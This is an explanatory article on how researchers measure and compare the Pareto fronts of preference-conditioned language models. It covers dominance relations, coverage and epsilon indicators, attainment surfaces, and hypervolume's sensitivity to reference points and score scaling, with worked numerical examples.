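# Measuring the Pareto front of a single preference-conditioned language model

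## How one model's range of trade-offs is turned into a curve

A preference-conditioned language model is a single model that receives, with each request, a statement of how much the user cares about several qualities of the answer, and adapts its answer accordingly. Developers build such models because the qualities people want often conflict. For example, a model that explains everything in full will sometimes explain how to do harm, but one that refuses at the first hint of danger is of little use to a chemist. The model's Pareto front is the set of trade-offs from which no quality can improve without another getting worse. Measuring it means finding out which combinations of qualities the model can deliver as the user's priorities change.

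*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) shows how one such model, MAESTRO, answers a user who asks which animals they can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks, elk, bear and more. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, it gives a shorter list and adds advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declines to answer.

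### Objectives, scores and weights

Researchers call each quality an objective. Helpfulness and harmlessness are the most common pair, and humour and the faithfulness of a summary to its original also appear often. Training or testing a model on an objective requires a score for how well an answer meets it. That score usually comes from a reward model, a second model used only to score answers.

A reward model learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard assumption about these choices, the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities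 match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so a single score has no meaning by itself. If one answer scores 2 and another scores 1, people should prefer the first about 73% of the time.

Lee and colleagues take their humour score from a classifier for humorous text, which in effect rewards brief, casual replies over long ones. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) scores conciseness with a simple function of the answer's length. In such experiments an objective is whatever its scorer measures, so any fault in the scorer carries over to the results.

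A weight vector expresses the user's priorities as nonnegative numbers, one per objective, that sum to one. With two objectives, (0.8, 0.2) puts 80% of the weight on the first. The set of all such vectors is a simplex. For two objectives it is a line segment, and for three it is a triangle whose corners each put all the weight on one objective.

Training usually maximises the weighted sum of the scores, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …. Suppose a detailed answer scores 3 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness, and a cautious answer to the same prompt scores 1 and 2. At equal weights, the detailed answer has the higher sum, 2 against 1.5. With weights of 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on harmlessness, the cautious answer has the higher sum, 1.8 against 1.4. The reinforcement-learning recipe that Zhou and colleagues describe also subtracts a penalty, β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the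 model in training assigns to answer y given prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under the model it started from. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

Zhong and colleagues also try another way of combining the scores, the weighted Tchebycheff rule. It multiplies each objective's shortfall from an ideal score by that objective's weight, and training then aims to reduce the largest product.

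### From answers to points

The evaluator first chooses a fixed set of prompts that were not used in training. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) drew 2,000 at random from their test set. Every method being compared should answer the same prompts, because prompts differ in how much harm they tend to elicit and how much help they require.

The next step is to choose a grid of weight vectors. For two objectives, it is common to use eleven, from (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.9) through to (1, 0). Lee and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues both use this grid, and Yang and colleagues list the same steps but count them as ten. The grid grows quickly with the number of objectives. Steps of 1/k over m objectives give (k + m − 1)! / (k! (m − 1)!) vectors, so a step of 0.2 gives 21 vectors for three objectives, 56 for four and 126 for five. Zhong and colleagues evaluated all of these. For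 ten objectives they widened the step to 0.25, which still left 715 vectors to evaluate. Lee and colleagues use only 13 vectors for three objectives, taken from the corners, edges and interior of the triangle of possible weights.

The model then answers every prompt at every weight vector. With 2,000 prompts, 11 vectors and one answer each, it produces 22,000 answers. Each reward model scores each answer, and the evaluator averages the scores separately for each weight vector and each objective. The average for objective i at weight vector w is (1/n) Σⱼ rᵢ(xⱼ, yⱼ), where rᵢ is the reward model for objective i, yⱼ is the model's answer to prompt xⱼ at w, and n is the number of prompts. The averages for one weight vector together form one evaluated point. The weights affect the model's answers but are not used in the averaging.

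Models that behave very differently can have the same average scores. A model that gives a moderately helpful, moderately careful answer to every prompt may land on the same point as one that fully answers half the prompts and refuses the other half.

With two objectives, the evaluator puts one on each axis, plots one point per weight vector, usually labeled with its weights, and joins the points with a line. Points further up and to the right are better. Some points may be dominated, meaning that another point from the same method is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. The points that remain after the evaluator removes these form the method's empirical front. Yang and colleagues compare methods by looking for the outermost curve.

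The lines between the points are interpolated. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, trained a model on the eleven usual vectors and checked the gaps by testing it on four random sets of vectors not used in training. They saw no obvious drop in quality.

The axes can show measures other than reward scores. When Zhong and colleagues train with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, they plot accuracy. This is the share of labelled pairs in which training raised the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the starting model, by more than that of the rejected one. For problems with three to ten chat qualities, such as formality and creativity, they report the model's loss on test examples of each quality, where lower is better.

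### Why the curve is an estimate from below

Papers often label the plotted curve "Pareto front", but the true front runs through the best trade-offs that any attainable model can reach, and nobody can enumerate those models. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rewarded soups* that a better starting model, algorithm, dataset or choice of settings could always raise the scores. They conclude that the true front is unknown in real applications and that researchers have to define it relative to a particular training procedure.

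Each evaluated point is a trade-off that an existing model achieved, so the true front must pass through that point or beyond it. The curve is therefore an estimate from below, although sampling error can make an average over 2,000 prompts slightly too high.

The gap between the curve and the front partly reflects training choices. Lee and colleagues trained a conditioned model under several rules for drawing weight vectors. A rule that favoured balanced weights worked well for harmlessness against helpfulness, but the curve collapsed for humour against helpfulness. A rule that favoured extreme weights recovered the front for that pair, which shows that the missing trade-offs were attainable.

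The weighted sum can also leave a gap. Suppose only three models are attainable, with average scores (0, 4), (1.8, 1.8) and (4, 0). Neither outer model beats the middle one on both objectives, so the middle one belongs on the front. But for any weights that sum to 1, one of the outer models has a weighted sum of at least 2, while the middle model has 1.8, so training on the weighted sum will never select the middle model. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) starts from this limitation, that fixed weights provably miss the parts of a front that bend inwards.

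It is less clear how much this matters for language models. Zhong and colleagues prove that the weighted sum recovers the whole front if the model can represent every possible distribution over answers and training reaches the optimum at each weight vector. The first condition removes the dent in the example. A model that can answer like the (0, 4) model half the time and like the (4, 0) model the other half would average (2, 2), which is better than the middle model on both scores. Real models usually adjust only a small share of their parameters, and whether they come close enough to these conditions has to be tested.

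### The methods a conditioned model competes with

Researchers can't obtain the true front, so they compare one method's curve with another's. The methods differ in where the preference weights enter and in how many models the developer must train and store.

The most direct approach is to train a separate model for each weight vector, usually called MORLHF (multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback). The developer trains each model on the weighted sum of the objectives given by its vector. The weights are used only during training, and a user later picks the finished model closest to their priorities. Eleven weight vectors require eleven models, all of which the developer must keep. MODPO, proposed by Zhou and colleagues, replaces the reinforcement learning with a direct fit to preference data but still needs one model per weight vector.

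A rewarded soup uses one model per objective, each starting from the same pre-trained network and trained on a single reward. For two objectives with weights (w₁, w₂), the developer averages the parameters of the two models in those proportions, θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂, and obtains a new network with no further training. The developer stores only these two models, no matter how many weightings the grid contains.

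*Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also merges one model per objective, but trains each model on a mixture of all the rewards. Each model's own objective gets the largest share, β, and the others split the rest equally. The method then converts the user's weights into merging coefficients that account for these mixtures. With two objectives and β = 0.7, a request for (0.7, 0.3) returns the first model unchanged, and a request for (0.5, 0.5) averages the two models equally.

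*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced multi-objective decoding, which leaves the models' parameters unchanged. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for each position it gives every candidate token a probability. Multi-objective decoding runs one model per objective, combines their predictions in the proportions the user asks for, and chooses the next token from the result. The developer has to train and keep a model for each objective, and run all of them for every token.

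Conditioning requires training only one model. Four conditioned methods supply the weights through the prompt. Rewards-in-Context (RiC), by Yang and colleagues, puts scores in the prompt instead of weights. In training, each prompt contains the scores its answer received; in use, a formula converts the weights into target scores. In the version they mostly use, with two objectives, a weight of at least 0.5 sets an objective's target to its maximum score, and a weight of 0.3 sets it 60% of the way from the minimum to the maximum. According to Lee and colleagues, MO-ODPO, an online form of direct preference optimisation, puts the weights in a text prefix. MOC, by He and colleagues, places them before the prompt as tagged numbers. MAESTRO states them in plain words, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful, and during training samples more of the weight vectors on which the model currently performs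 worst.

Panacea and CLP (conditional language policy) build the user's preference weights into the network. Panacea adds a small trainable matrix to each frozen layer and factors it as UΣVᵀ, where Σ is a diagonal matrix whose entries, the singular values, set the strength of each component. Some of those entries are learned numbers, and the rest are the user's weights times a learned scaling factor, so changing the weights changes every layer. Zhong and colleagues count this as one model to train and keep, but Lee and colleagues list it as more than one because it holds separate parameters for each objective. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), CLP injects the weights into the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another. Lee and colleagues write that CLP forms the model by mixing copies of some parameters in proportions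 that depend on the weights.

### Two sets of scores to compare

An invented example shows why the comparison needs care. Conditioned model C and rewarded soup S both answer the same prompts at five weight vectors, and the same two reward models score the answers. Each pair gives the average score on the first objective, then the second.

| Weight on first objective | Weight on second objective | Conditioned model C | Soup S |
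|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (1, 5) | (0, 6) |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | (2, 4.5) | (1.5, 4) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (3, 4) | (3, 3) |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | (4, 3) | (4, 2) |
| 1 | 0 | (4.5, 1) | (6, 0) |

On a plot, the curve for C lies further out in the middle, while the curve for S extends further along both axes. S can reach 6, the highest possible score, on either objective while scoring 0 on the other. C never reaches 6 or falls to 0 on either objective.

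## Dominance: when one set of trade-offs beats another

Deciding whether conditioned model C or soup S is better requires a definition of "better" for whole sets of points. The usual definition starts from a comparison of two points.

One point dominates another if it is nowhere worse and somewhere better, so (3, 4) dominates (3, 3). A point weakly dominates another if it scores at least as high on every objective, so equal points weakly dominate each other. Two points are incomparable when neither weakly dominates the other, as with (3, 4) and (6, 0). Incomparable points are not tied, since someone who cares almost only about the first objective will prefer (6, 0), but dominance doesn't depend on anyone's weights.

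A model is Pareto optimal if no attainable model dominates it, and weakly Pareto optimal if no attainable model beats it on every objective at once. The difference matters at the ends of a curve, where all the weight is on one objective. Suppose two attainable models score (6, 0) and (6, 1), and no model scores above 6 on the first objective. The (6, 0) model is only weakly Pareto optimal, because the other scores higher on the second objective and the same on the first. Training with all the weight on the first objective cannot distinguish them, since both have a weighted sum of 6. As Lee and colleagues note, maximising a weighted sum guarantees Pareto optimality only when every weight is positive. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which the usual grid includes, guarantee only weak Pareto optimality.

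### From points to sets

Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2003), in *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers*, extended dominance to sets. They were studying evolutionary algorithms, which return many trade-offs from one run, and their objectives are costs to minimise, so for reward scores the inequalities turn round. They compare empirical fronts, and define four relations between two such sets A and B, from weakest to strongest:

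- A weakly dominates B if, for every point in B, A has a point that weakly dominates it.
- A is better than B if A weakly dominates B and B does not weakly dominate A.
- A dominates B if, for every point in B, A has a point that dominates it.
- A strictly dominates B if, for every point in B, A has a point that is higher on every objective.

If A contains all of B's points and one extra point that B doesn't cover, A is better than B but does not dominate it, because the shared points are equal.

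In the example, C's point (3, 4) dominates both (1.5, 4) and (3, 3) in S, and C's point (4, 3) dominates (4, 2). No point in C reaches 6 on either objective, so none dominates S's endpoints, (0, 6) and (6, 0). The two sets are therefore incomparable, even though no point in S dominates any of C's five points.

The mean of C's points is (2.9, 3.5) and the mean of S's points is (2.9, 3), so C's mean dominates S's mean even though C does not dominate S. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* reports such averages in its tables, warns that better averages do not guarantee true Pareto optimality, and also plots the full fronts.

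### Three claims of different strength

The weakest claim a paper can make for a method is that no tested rival dominates it. This is true of both C and S, but it is also true of any method with the single highest score on one objective, however badly it does on the others.

Showing that the method dominates its rivals is harder, because it has to dominate every rival point. A single undominated point, such as S's (0, 6), is enough to disprove the claim.

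A model is Pareto optimal if no attainable model dominates it. Nobody can enumerate every attainable model, so experiments can show that a model is not Pareto optimal but cannot show that it is. For example, if C's (3, 4) model is attainable under the same conditions, S's (3, 3) model is not Pareto optimal.

Papers often blur these claims. Zhong and colleagues describe Panacea's answers as Pareto optimal on the basis of their conditional theorem about the weighted sum, but their experiments support only the claim that its curves beat those of the methods they tested. Lee and colleagues report that MAESTRO attains the "best Pareto front" on most tasks, which also means best among the methods compared. They also prove that a conditioned model is approximately Pareto optimal wherever all the weights are positive, provided it comes within a small margin of the best attainable weighted sum at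 every weight vector. Experiments can't check that condition because the best attainable sums are unknown.

### Measuring how far one set covers another

In most comparisons, as in the example, neither set dominates the other. Two measures quantify how close each set comes to dominating the other, and each measure gives one number per direction.

Two-set coverage is the share of one set's points that the other set weakly dominates. Despite the name, it does not measure how much of the range of trade-offs a set reaches. C covers three of S's five points, so its coverage of S is 0.6, while S's coverage of C is 0 because it covers none of C's points. An evaluator needs both values because one does not determine the other. A value of 1 means the covering set weakly dominates the other. Both values here are below 1, which confirms the sets are incomparable.

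Coverage ignores the size of each win, so a margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 3. It also depends on which points the evaluator chose to test, so it can change even when neither model does. If S had six more evaluated points in the middle, and C dominated all of them, C's coverage of S would rise from 0.6 to 9/11, or 0.82. If S's developers had evaluated only its two ends, coverage would fall to 0.

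The additive epsilon indicator measures the size of the gap. It is the smallest amount that, added to every score in set A, would make A weakly dominate B:

ε(A, B) = max over b in B of [ min over a in A of [ max over i of (bᵢ − aᵢ) ] ]

The innermost step finds the objective on which point a falls furthest short of point b. The middle step picks the point in A with the smallest such shortfall, and the outer step keeps the worst case in B. For S's point (6, 0), the smallest shortfall is 1.5, from C's point (4.5, 1). For (0, 6), it is 1, from (1, 5). C already covers S's other three points, so C must rise by 1.5 to cover S, while S must rise by only 1 to cover C.

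Coverage therefore favors C, which covers more of its rival's points, while epsilon favors S, which needs the smaller lift. Epsilon reflects only the worst case, and here (6, 0) alone sets C's figure. It also treats one unit on the first objective as equal to one unit on the second, although two reward models rarely share a scale. Halving every score on the first objective would leave coverage and the ranking of answers unchanged, but it would lower C's epsilon from 1.5 to 1 and S's from 1 to 0.75, and (0, 6) would then set C's figure.

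Zitzler and colleagues recommend the epsilon indicator, which has an additive and a multiplicative form, for general statements about dominance. The multiplicative form gives the factor by which one set is worse than another. It requires positive scores and a meaningful zero, but only the differences between reward model scores are meaningful. In the additive form, set A is better than set B exactly when ε(A, B) ≤ 0 and ε(B, A) > 0.

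Pairwise measures become unwieldy as the number of methods grows, since five methods produce twenty numbers. Each method could instead get its own score, or a few, such as one for quality and one for spread. But Zitzler and colleagues prove that no finite list of such scores is always enough to determine whether one set is better than another. Their proof uses a line that slopes down from upper left to lower right. No point on the line dominates another, so any selection of its points is a possible front. A rule that always detected the better set would have to score every two of these fronts differently. That is impossible because, for any finite k, there are more such fronts than lists of k numbers, so some different fronts must receive identical scores.

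The theorem covers sets of any size, but real evaluations have perhaps eleven points. If the number of points is capped, a single number could in principle encode every coordinate in its digits, but the difference between two such numbers would mean nothing. In practice, the limit still applies to the single-set scores that people actually use. For example, if one set has a higher hypervolume, the other set cannot be better, but the two may be incomparable.

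### Supported points and random mixing

Training on a weighted sum can miss a point that belongs on the front, as happened with the model scoring (1.8, 1.8) earlier. Researchers call the points it can find "supported". A point is supported if, for some weight vector, no other attainable point has a higher weighted sum. On a two-objective plot, if you slide a ruler outwards at a slope set by the weights, the last attainable points it touches are supported.

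If S's five points were the only attainable models, (1.5, 4) would be unsupported too. At unequal weights, one of the two ends has the highest weighted sum. At equal weights, the other four points tie at 3, while (1.5, 4) reaches only 2.75. The points (3, 3) and (4, 2) are therefore supported only at equal weights. Training at those weights does not favor any of the four tied points, so evaluated points can bunch together on a straight stretch of front.

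Choosing randomly between two models fills such a gap, as the half-and-half mix that averaged (2, 2) showed earlier. If a developer sends each prompt to model A with probability p and to model B otherwise, the expected average score is p·a + (1 − p)·b, where a and b are the two models' points. Varying p from 0 to 1 reaches every point on the straight line between a and b. A conditioned model can do this without a second network, because the software can pick one of two weight vectors at random before each request.

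Mixing only S's two ends reaches every point on the line between them, where the two scores add up to 6. This line passes through C's (1, 5) and contains (4.5, 1.5), which dominates C's (4.5, 1). S's coverage of C therefore rises from 0 to 0.4, while C's three middle points stay above the line. The line between two single-objective models is an easy benchmark to compute. A conditioned model that falls below it has worse average scores than a random choice between those two models.

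The benchmark applies to average scores, but each user receives only one answer. If someone asks for a balance of help and caution and randomly gets either full instructions or a refusal, neither answer is balanced. A model that reaches (3, 3) with consistently moderate answers may serve that person better than a mix with the same average.

### Do fixed weights miss part of the front?

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment* uses the ruler picture to argue against fixed weights. Lu and colleagues argue that the problem becomes critical in online reinforcement learning, because the map from a model's parameters to its scores is highly non-linear and non-convex. They propose adjusting the weights during training.

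The set of attainable scores can be convex even when the map from a model's parameters to its scores is complicated. Call a class of models closed under mixing if, for any two models in it, the class also contains one that answers exactly as a random choice between them would, with any probabilities. The set of attainable points then includes the whole line segment between any two of its members, so it is convex, and every Pareto optimal point of a convex set is supported. This still holds with the penalty for moving away from the starting model, because the penalty on a mix is never larger than the weighted average of the two models' penalties. In the theorem by Zhong and colleagues, the condition on what the model can represent ensures that the class is closed under mixing.

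A real network that doesn't meet that condition might copy either of two models well but still be unable to copy a random choice between them. So the objection can hold for one network run at one fixed setting. It is much weaker for a deployed system that can randomise outside the network, if only average scores matter.

The experiments by Lu and colleagues do not settle whether the front has a dent. On maths problems, with the training algorithm GRPO, their gradient-based method averaged 0.836 on accuracy, 0.980 on clarity and 650 tokens per answer along its front. Equal fixed weights gave 0.830, 0.960 and 861 tokens. Lu and colleagues report that the full front dominates the fixed-weight fronts. But a model that dominates another has a higher weighted sum at any positive weights, so fixed-weight training that had reached its maximum could not have ended at a dominated point. The dominance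 is therefore evidence that the fixed-weight runs did not reach their maximum. A possible reason given in the paper is that the objectives saturate at different times, with conciseness at its best around step 165 and clarity only after step 240. Evidence for a dent would be a new point between the fixed-weight points that no choice of weights selects.

### When the points themselves are uncertain

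Every evaluated point is an average over a sample of prompts, so a different sample would give a different point. The standard error of an average is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores across prompts and n is the number of prompts. If s is 2, a test on 2,000 prompts gives a standard error of about 0.045.

Comparing two methods on the same prompts gives a more precise test. The evaluator subtracts one method's score from the other's on each prompt and computes the standard error of the differences. The variance of the differences is s_A² + s_B² − 2ρs_As_B, where ρ is the correlation between the two methods' scores. With independent samples of prompts, the standard error in this example would be 0.063. With the same prompts and a correlation of 0.8, it falls to 0.028, so a gap of 0.1 is about 3.5 standard errors instead of 1.6.

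Noise alone can make one model score higher than another on every objective and so appear to dominate it. Suppose two models are equally good and the errors on two objectives are independent. Each model has a one-in-four chance of scoring higher on both, so half the time one will appear to dominate the other. A careful claim of dominance therefore requires the difference on each objective to be clearly above zero, or clearly not below zero where a tie is enough.

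Standard errors over prompts describe one trained model. They don't measure how much its scores would change if the developer retrained it with another random seed, which changes things like the order of the data and the answers sampled in training. More test prompts cannot reduce that uncertainty. Suppose three training runs score 2.8, 3.0 and 3.4 on one objective. The mean is 3.07 and the standard error is 0.18, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.76 on either side of the mean.

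Seeds also affect the methods differently. All eleven points of a conditioned model come from one training run, so a lucky run can raise the whole curve, and the eleven comparisons with a rival are not independent. When each point comes from a separately trained model, the errors tend to make the curve jagged.

### Why the best of many points is too good

When scores are noisy, removing dominated points favours the lucky ones. Suppose an evaluator scores twenty checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and every checkpoint has a true average of 3 on both objectives. Each measured average has a standard error of 0.05, independent across checkpoints and objectives. The highest score on each objective will typically be about 3.09. On average, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6, of the checkpoints will be undominated. Plotted together, these points slope from upper left to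 lower right, which looks like a trade-off even though the checkpoints all have the same true averages.

Selection bias grows with the number of candidates, so a method evaluated at a hundred weight vectors has an advantage over one evaluated at eleven. The remedy is to choose the points on one set of prompts and report their scores on a fresh set, using the same number of candidates for every method. Plotting the dominated points as well lets readers see how much selection took place.

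Lu and colleagues build their fronts from checkpoints saved during training. With one algorithm, REINFORCE, results varied so much between identical runs that they trained each method three times and reported only the run that converged fastest. They did the same for the baselines, but the reported run is still better than a typical one, and this selection favors methods whose runs vary more.

### Attainment surfaces

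Zitzler and colleagues assumed a single run per method and left noise between runs to later work. Fonseca and Fleming (1996), in *On the Performance Assessment and Comparison of Stochastic Multiobjective Optimizers*, had already proposed a way to handle this noise. For each run, they draw a boundary, called the attainment surface, between the score combinations that at least one point in the run weakly dominates and those that no point reaches. With two objectives, the surface is a staircase. They advise against smooth interpolation because nobody knows whether solutions exist between the points. For language models, randomly mixing two settings justifies a straight line between their points, but only for average scores.

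With several runs, each combination of scores has an attainment frequency, the share of runs that reached it. The 50% attainment surface marks the combinations reached in half the runs and serves as a median. To estimate it, Fonseca and Fleming draw diagonal lines across the plot, note where each run's staircase crosses them, and take the median crossing on each line. The 25% and 75% surfaces show the spread.

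Fonseca and Fleming ran two genetic algorithms 21 times each on a control-engineering problem. Only algorithm B included a mechanism that pushes solutions apart. At the 95% confidence level, median tests along the combined 50% surface showed B ahead of A at the extremes and behind in the middle. At 99%, B's deficit in the middle was no longer significant. The method shows where on the front one optimiser beats another, which a single verdict of "incomparable" would not show. Fonseca and Fleming acknowledge that each frequency applies to one combination of scores, not to the whole surface. They also acknowledge that an overall significance level is hard to state because there are many tests and neighbouring ones depend on each other.

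Twenty-one runs is a lot for a language model, but the compute needed differs greatly between methods. Lee and colleagues put one MAESTRO training run at 8.95 GPU hours, about a tenth of the compute needed to train a separate model for every weight vector. Repeating it 21 times would take about 190 GPU hours, against roughly 1,900 for the separate models.

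## Hypervolume: what it measures and what moves it

Researchers who want one number per method, even when the methods are incomparable, often report hypervolume, the size of the region of score space that a method's points dominate. This is an area with two objectives and a volume with three, and the term also applies to more than three. Zhong and colleagues call hypervolume their primary metric.

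The region needs a lower limit, because a point dominates everything worse than itself and that space goes on forever. The evaluator therefore picks a poor outcome, the reference point, and counts only the score combinations that are at least as good as it. For a set A of evaluated points and a reference point z,

HV(A, z) = volume of { s : z ≤ s ≤ a for at least one a in A },

where each inequality must hold on every objective. Each point a accounts for a box with one corner at z and the opposite corner at a. The boxes overlap, and the hypervolume is the volume of their union, so shared space counts once. A dominated point adds nothing, because its box lies inside another one.

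### Computing it in slices

With two objectives, the evaluator sorts the points by the first score and cuts the region into vertical strips. The height of each strip is the best second score among the points that reach that far to the right. For C, with the reference point at (0, 0), the strips are:

| Stretch of the first objective | Best second score | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 to 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
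| 2 to 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 to 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 to 4.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The total is 17. S has strips of 4 × 1.5, 3 × 1.5 and 2 × 1, which add up to 12.5. Its endpoints, (0, 6) and (6, 0), add no area because each matches the reference point's score of 0 on one objective.

With three objectives, the evaluator cuts the volume into slabs along the third objective and finds the area of each slab as before. For example, the points could be (2, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 3), with the reference point at zero. Up to a height of 1, both points count and the area is 4, so the slab has a volume of 4. From 1 to 3, only the second point counts and the area is 1, so the slab has a volume of 2. The total is 6.

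For two objectives, computing the hypervolume is mostly sorting. Each further objective adds another layer of slicing, and the amount of computation grows steeply. For the 715 points that Zhong and colleagues evaluated on ten objectives, plain slicing could require computing more than 10¹⁸ two-objective areas in the worst case. Faster exact algorithms exist, and an estimate is often good enough.

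Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) describe one such estimate in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*. The method draws many rays from the reference point in random directions and measures how far each one travels before it leaves the dominated region. It then raises each distance to the power of the number of objectives and takes the average, which is proportional to the hypervolume. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of rays, but the bound on the error grows as objectives are added.

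### What a higher hypervolume guarantees

Hypervolume is popular because it is consistent with dominance. If set A weakly dominates set B, A covers every score combination that B covers, so A's hypervolume is at least as high for any reference point.

The better of two sets does not always have a higher hypervolume. S with its two endpoints is better than S without them, but both have a hypervolume of 12.5 from the reference point (0, 0). The better set is guaranteed a higher hypervolume only if the reference point lies below every evaluated point on every objective.

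A set can have a larger hypervolume without dominating the other. C scores 17 against 12.5, although the two sets are incomparable. Hypervolume adds up gains and losses from different parts of the plot, so a large gain in the middle can outweigh a loss at the ends. *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the indicator as measuring both convergence (how far out the points lie) and diversity (how widely they spread), but readers cannot tell from a single total which of the two produced it.

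Hypervolume also doesn't depend on which weight vector produced each point. A conditioned model that gave its most harmless answers to users who asked for helpfulness, and its most helpful answers to users who asked for harmlessness, could have the same hypervolume as one that followed every request.

### Moving the reference point

The reference point changes the figures for C and S even though no answer changes:

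| Reference point | C | S | C's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 8.5 | 5.5 | 55% |
| (0, 0) | 17 | 12.5 | 36% |
| (−1, −1) | 27.5 | 25.5 | 8% |
| (−2, −2) | 40 | 40.5 | −1% |
| (−5, −5) | 89.5 | 97.5 | −8% |

The ranking flips because moving the reference point farther away enlarges the area that only S covers but not the area that only C covers. C alone covers an area of 4.5 in the middle, where both scores are above zero, for every reference point at or below (0, 0). S alone covers two strips, one 1 unit thick above C's best second score of 5 and one 1.5 units thick to the right of C's best first score of 4.5. With the reference point at (−a, −b), the strips have a combined area of a + 1.5b. When a = b, this area reaches 4.5 at a = 1.8, where the two methods tie, and S leads at larger values.

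More generally, moving the reference point from (0, 0) to (−a, −b) adds a × (best second score) + b × (best first score) + ab to the hypervolume of any set whose scores are all at least zero. Only the best score on each objective enters this sum. With a distant reference point, the hypervolume therefore depends mostly on a method's two extremes and little on the trade-offs between them. With a close one, it depends mostly on the trade-offs, and at (1, 1) S's two endpoints add nothing.

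The reference point must be below the worst score on each objective for the endpoints to count at all. A simple case suggests how far below. Suppose the points are evenly spaced along a straight front from (0, 1) to (1, 0), neighbours differ by h on each objective, and the reference point is (−d, −d). Removing an inner point reduces the hypervolume by h², and removing an endpoint reduces it by h × d. These losses are equal when d = h, so a margin of one step gives every point the same influence. With eleven points, one step is a tenth of the range.

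Lee and colleagues use a margin of that size, though they give numerical stability as the reason. For each objective, they take the worst average score over all methods and weight vectors, then subtract a tenth of the range. This guarantees that every point lies above the reference, but it makes each method's hypervolume depend on which other methods are in the comparison.

With only C and S in the pool, the rule puts the reference at (−0.6, −0.6), and C leads by 23.1 to 20.1. Both methods dominate a poor method, D, with points at (−1.5, 1) and (1, −1.5), so adding D should have no bearing on which of them is better. But D lowers the worst score on each objective to −1.5 and widens the range to 7.5, which moves the reference to (−2.25, −2.25), and S then leads by 44.6 to 43.4. Adding weight vectors or repeated training runs to the pool can have the same effect, because the minimum of a pool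 can fall but never rise as the pool grows.

Percentage gains in hypervolume also depend on the reference point. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) study a reward model that adjusts its scores to match examples of preferences in its prompt. They report that more examples raise hypervolume by 4% on conflicting safety subsets of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. If accuracy on each of two subsets rose from 0.80 to 0.82, the hypervolume of that single point would rise by 5% with a reference point of (0, 0), but by 14% with (0.5, 0.5), the accuracy of guessing between two answers.

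### Changing the scale of the scores

The units of a reward model are largely arbitrary, so a measure should ideally not depend on them. Linear changes of scale don't affect how methods compare on hypervolume, provided the reference point changes with the scores. Adding a constant to one objective and to its reference value leaves hypervolume unchanged. Multiplying both by 5 makes every method's hypervolume five times larger, so the ratios between methods stay the same.

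Even a linear rescaling of the scores can reverse the ranking if the reference point isn't rescaled too. With the reference point at (−2, −2), S leads C by 40.5 to 40. If we double every score but leave the reference point there, C leads by 110 to 102, because doubling the scores has the same effect on the ranking as moving the reference point to (−1, −1).

A nonlinear change of scale can reverse the ranking even when the reference point changes with the scores. If every score x becomes 2^x, the reference becomes (0.25, 0.25), and C now gets about 237 and S about 183. Dominance between the points doesn't change, because the new scale preserves the order of the scores. But it stretches the top of each axis, so a small patch of the old plot at scores (a, b) now counts in proportion to 2^(a+b). The area that only C covers lies mostly where a + b is high, while S's strips extend down to where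 it is low.

Nonlinear changes of scale are easy to make by accident. Hong and colleagues write the Bradley–Terry probability for scores r₁ and r₂ as exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), which makes exp(r) as natural a measure of an answer's strength as r. Lee and colleagues score humour with a classifier's raw output, or logit. Converting the logit to a probability would keep the order of the answers but shrink the differences among very high scores and among very low ones. Zhong and colleagues exponentiate their results in one plot to make the results for Panacea easier to see.

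The example above transforms averages. Transforming each answer's score before averaging can also change which model has the higher average, and therefore change dominance. Suppose model A scores 2 on every answer, while model B scores 0 on half its answers and 3.9 on the rest. A has the higher average, 2 against 1.95. If each score s is replaced by 2^s before averaging, A averages 4 and B about 8.

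### How many points, and how many objectives

Testing more weight vectors can raise a method's hypervolume but never lower it, because each new point adds a box to the area already covered. On the straight front from (0, 1) to (1, 0), with the reference at (0, 0), five evenly spaced points give 0.375, eleven give 0.45, and the complete curve would give 0.5. Going from five points to eleven therefore adds 20% with no change in the quality of the models.

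Gu and colleagues compare six methods on helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method, ParetoHqD, trains a separate model for each weight vector on a few examples picked from near the dataset's best trade-offs. They use five weight vectors for MORLHF and MODPO, because these take a lot of compute to train, and eleven for the other methods. The hypervolume is 0.753 for ParetoHqD, 0.633 for RiC, 0.507 for MODPO, 0.378 for MORLHF, 0.361 for rewarded soups and 0.355 for multi-objective decoding.

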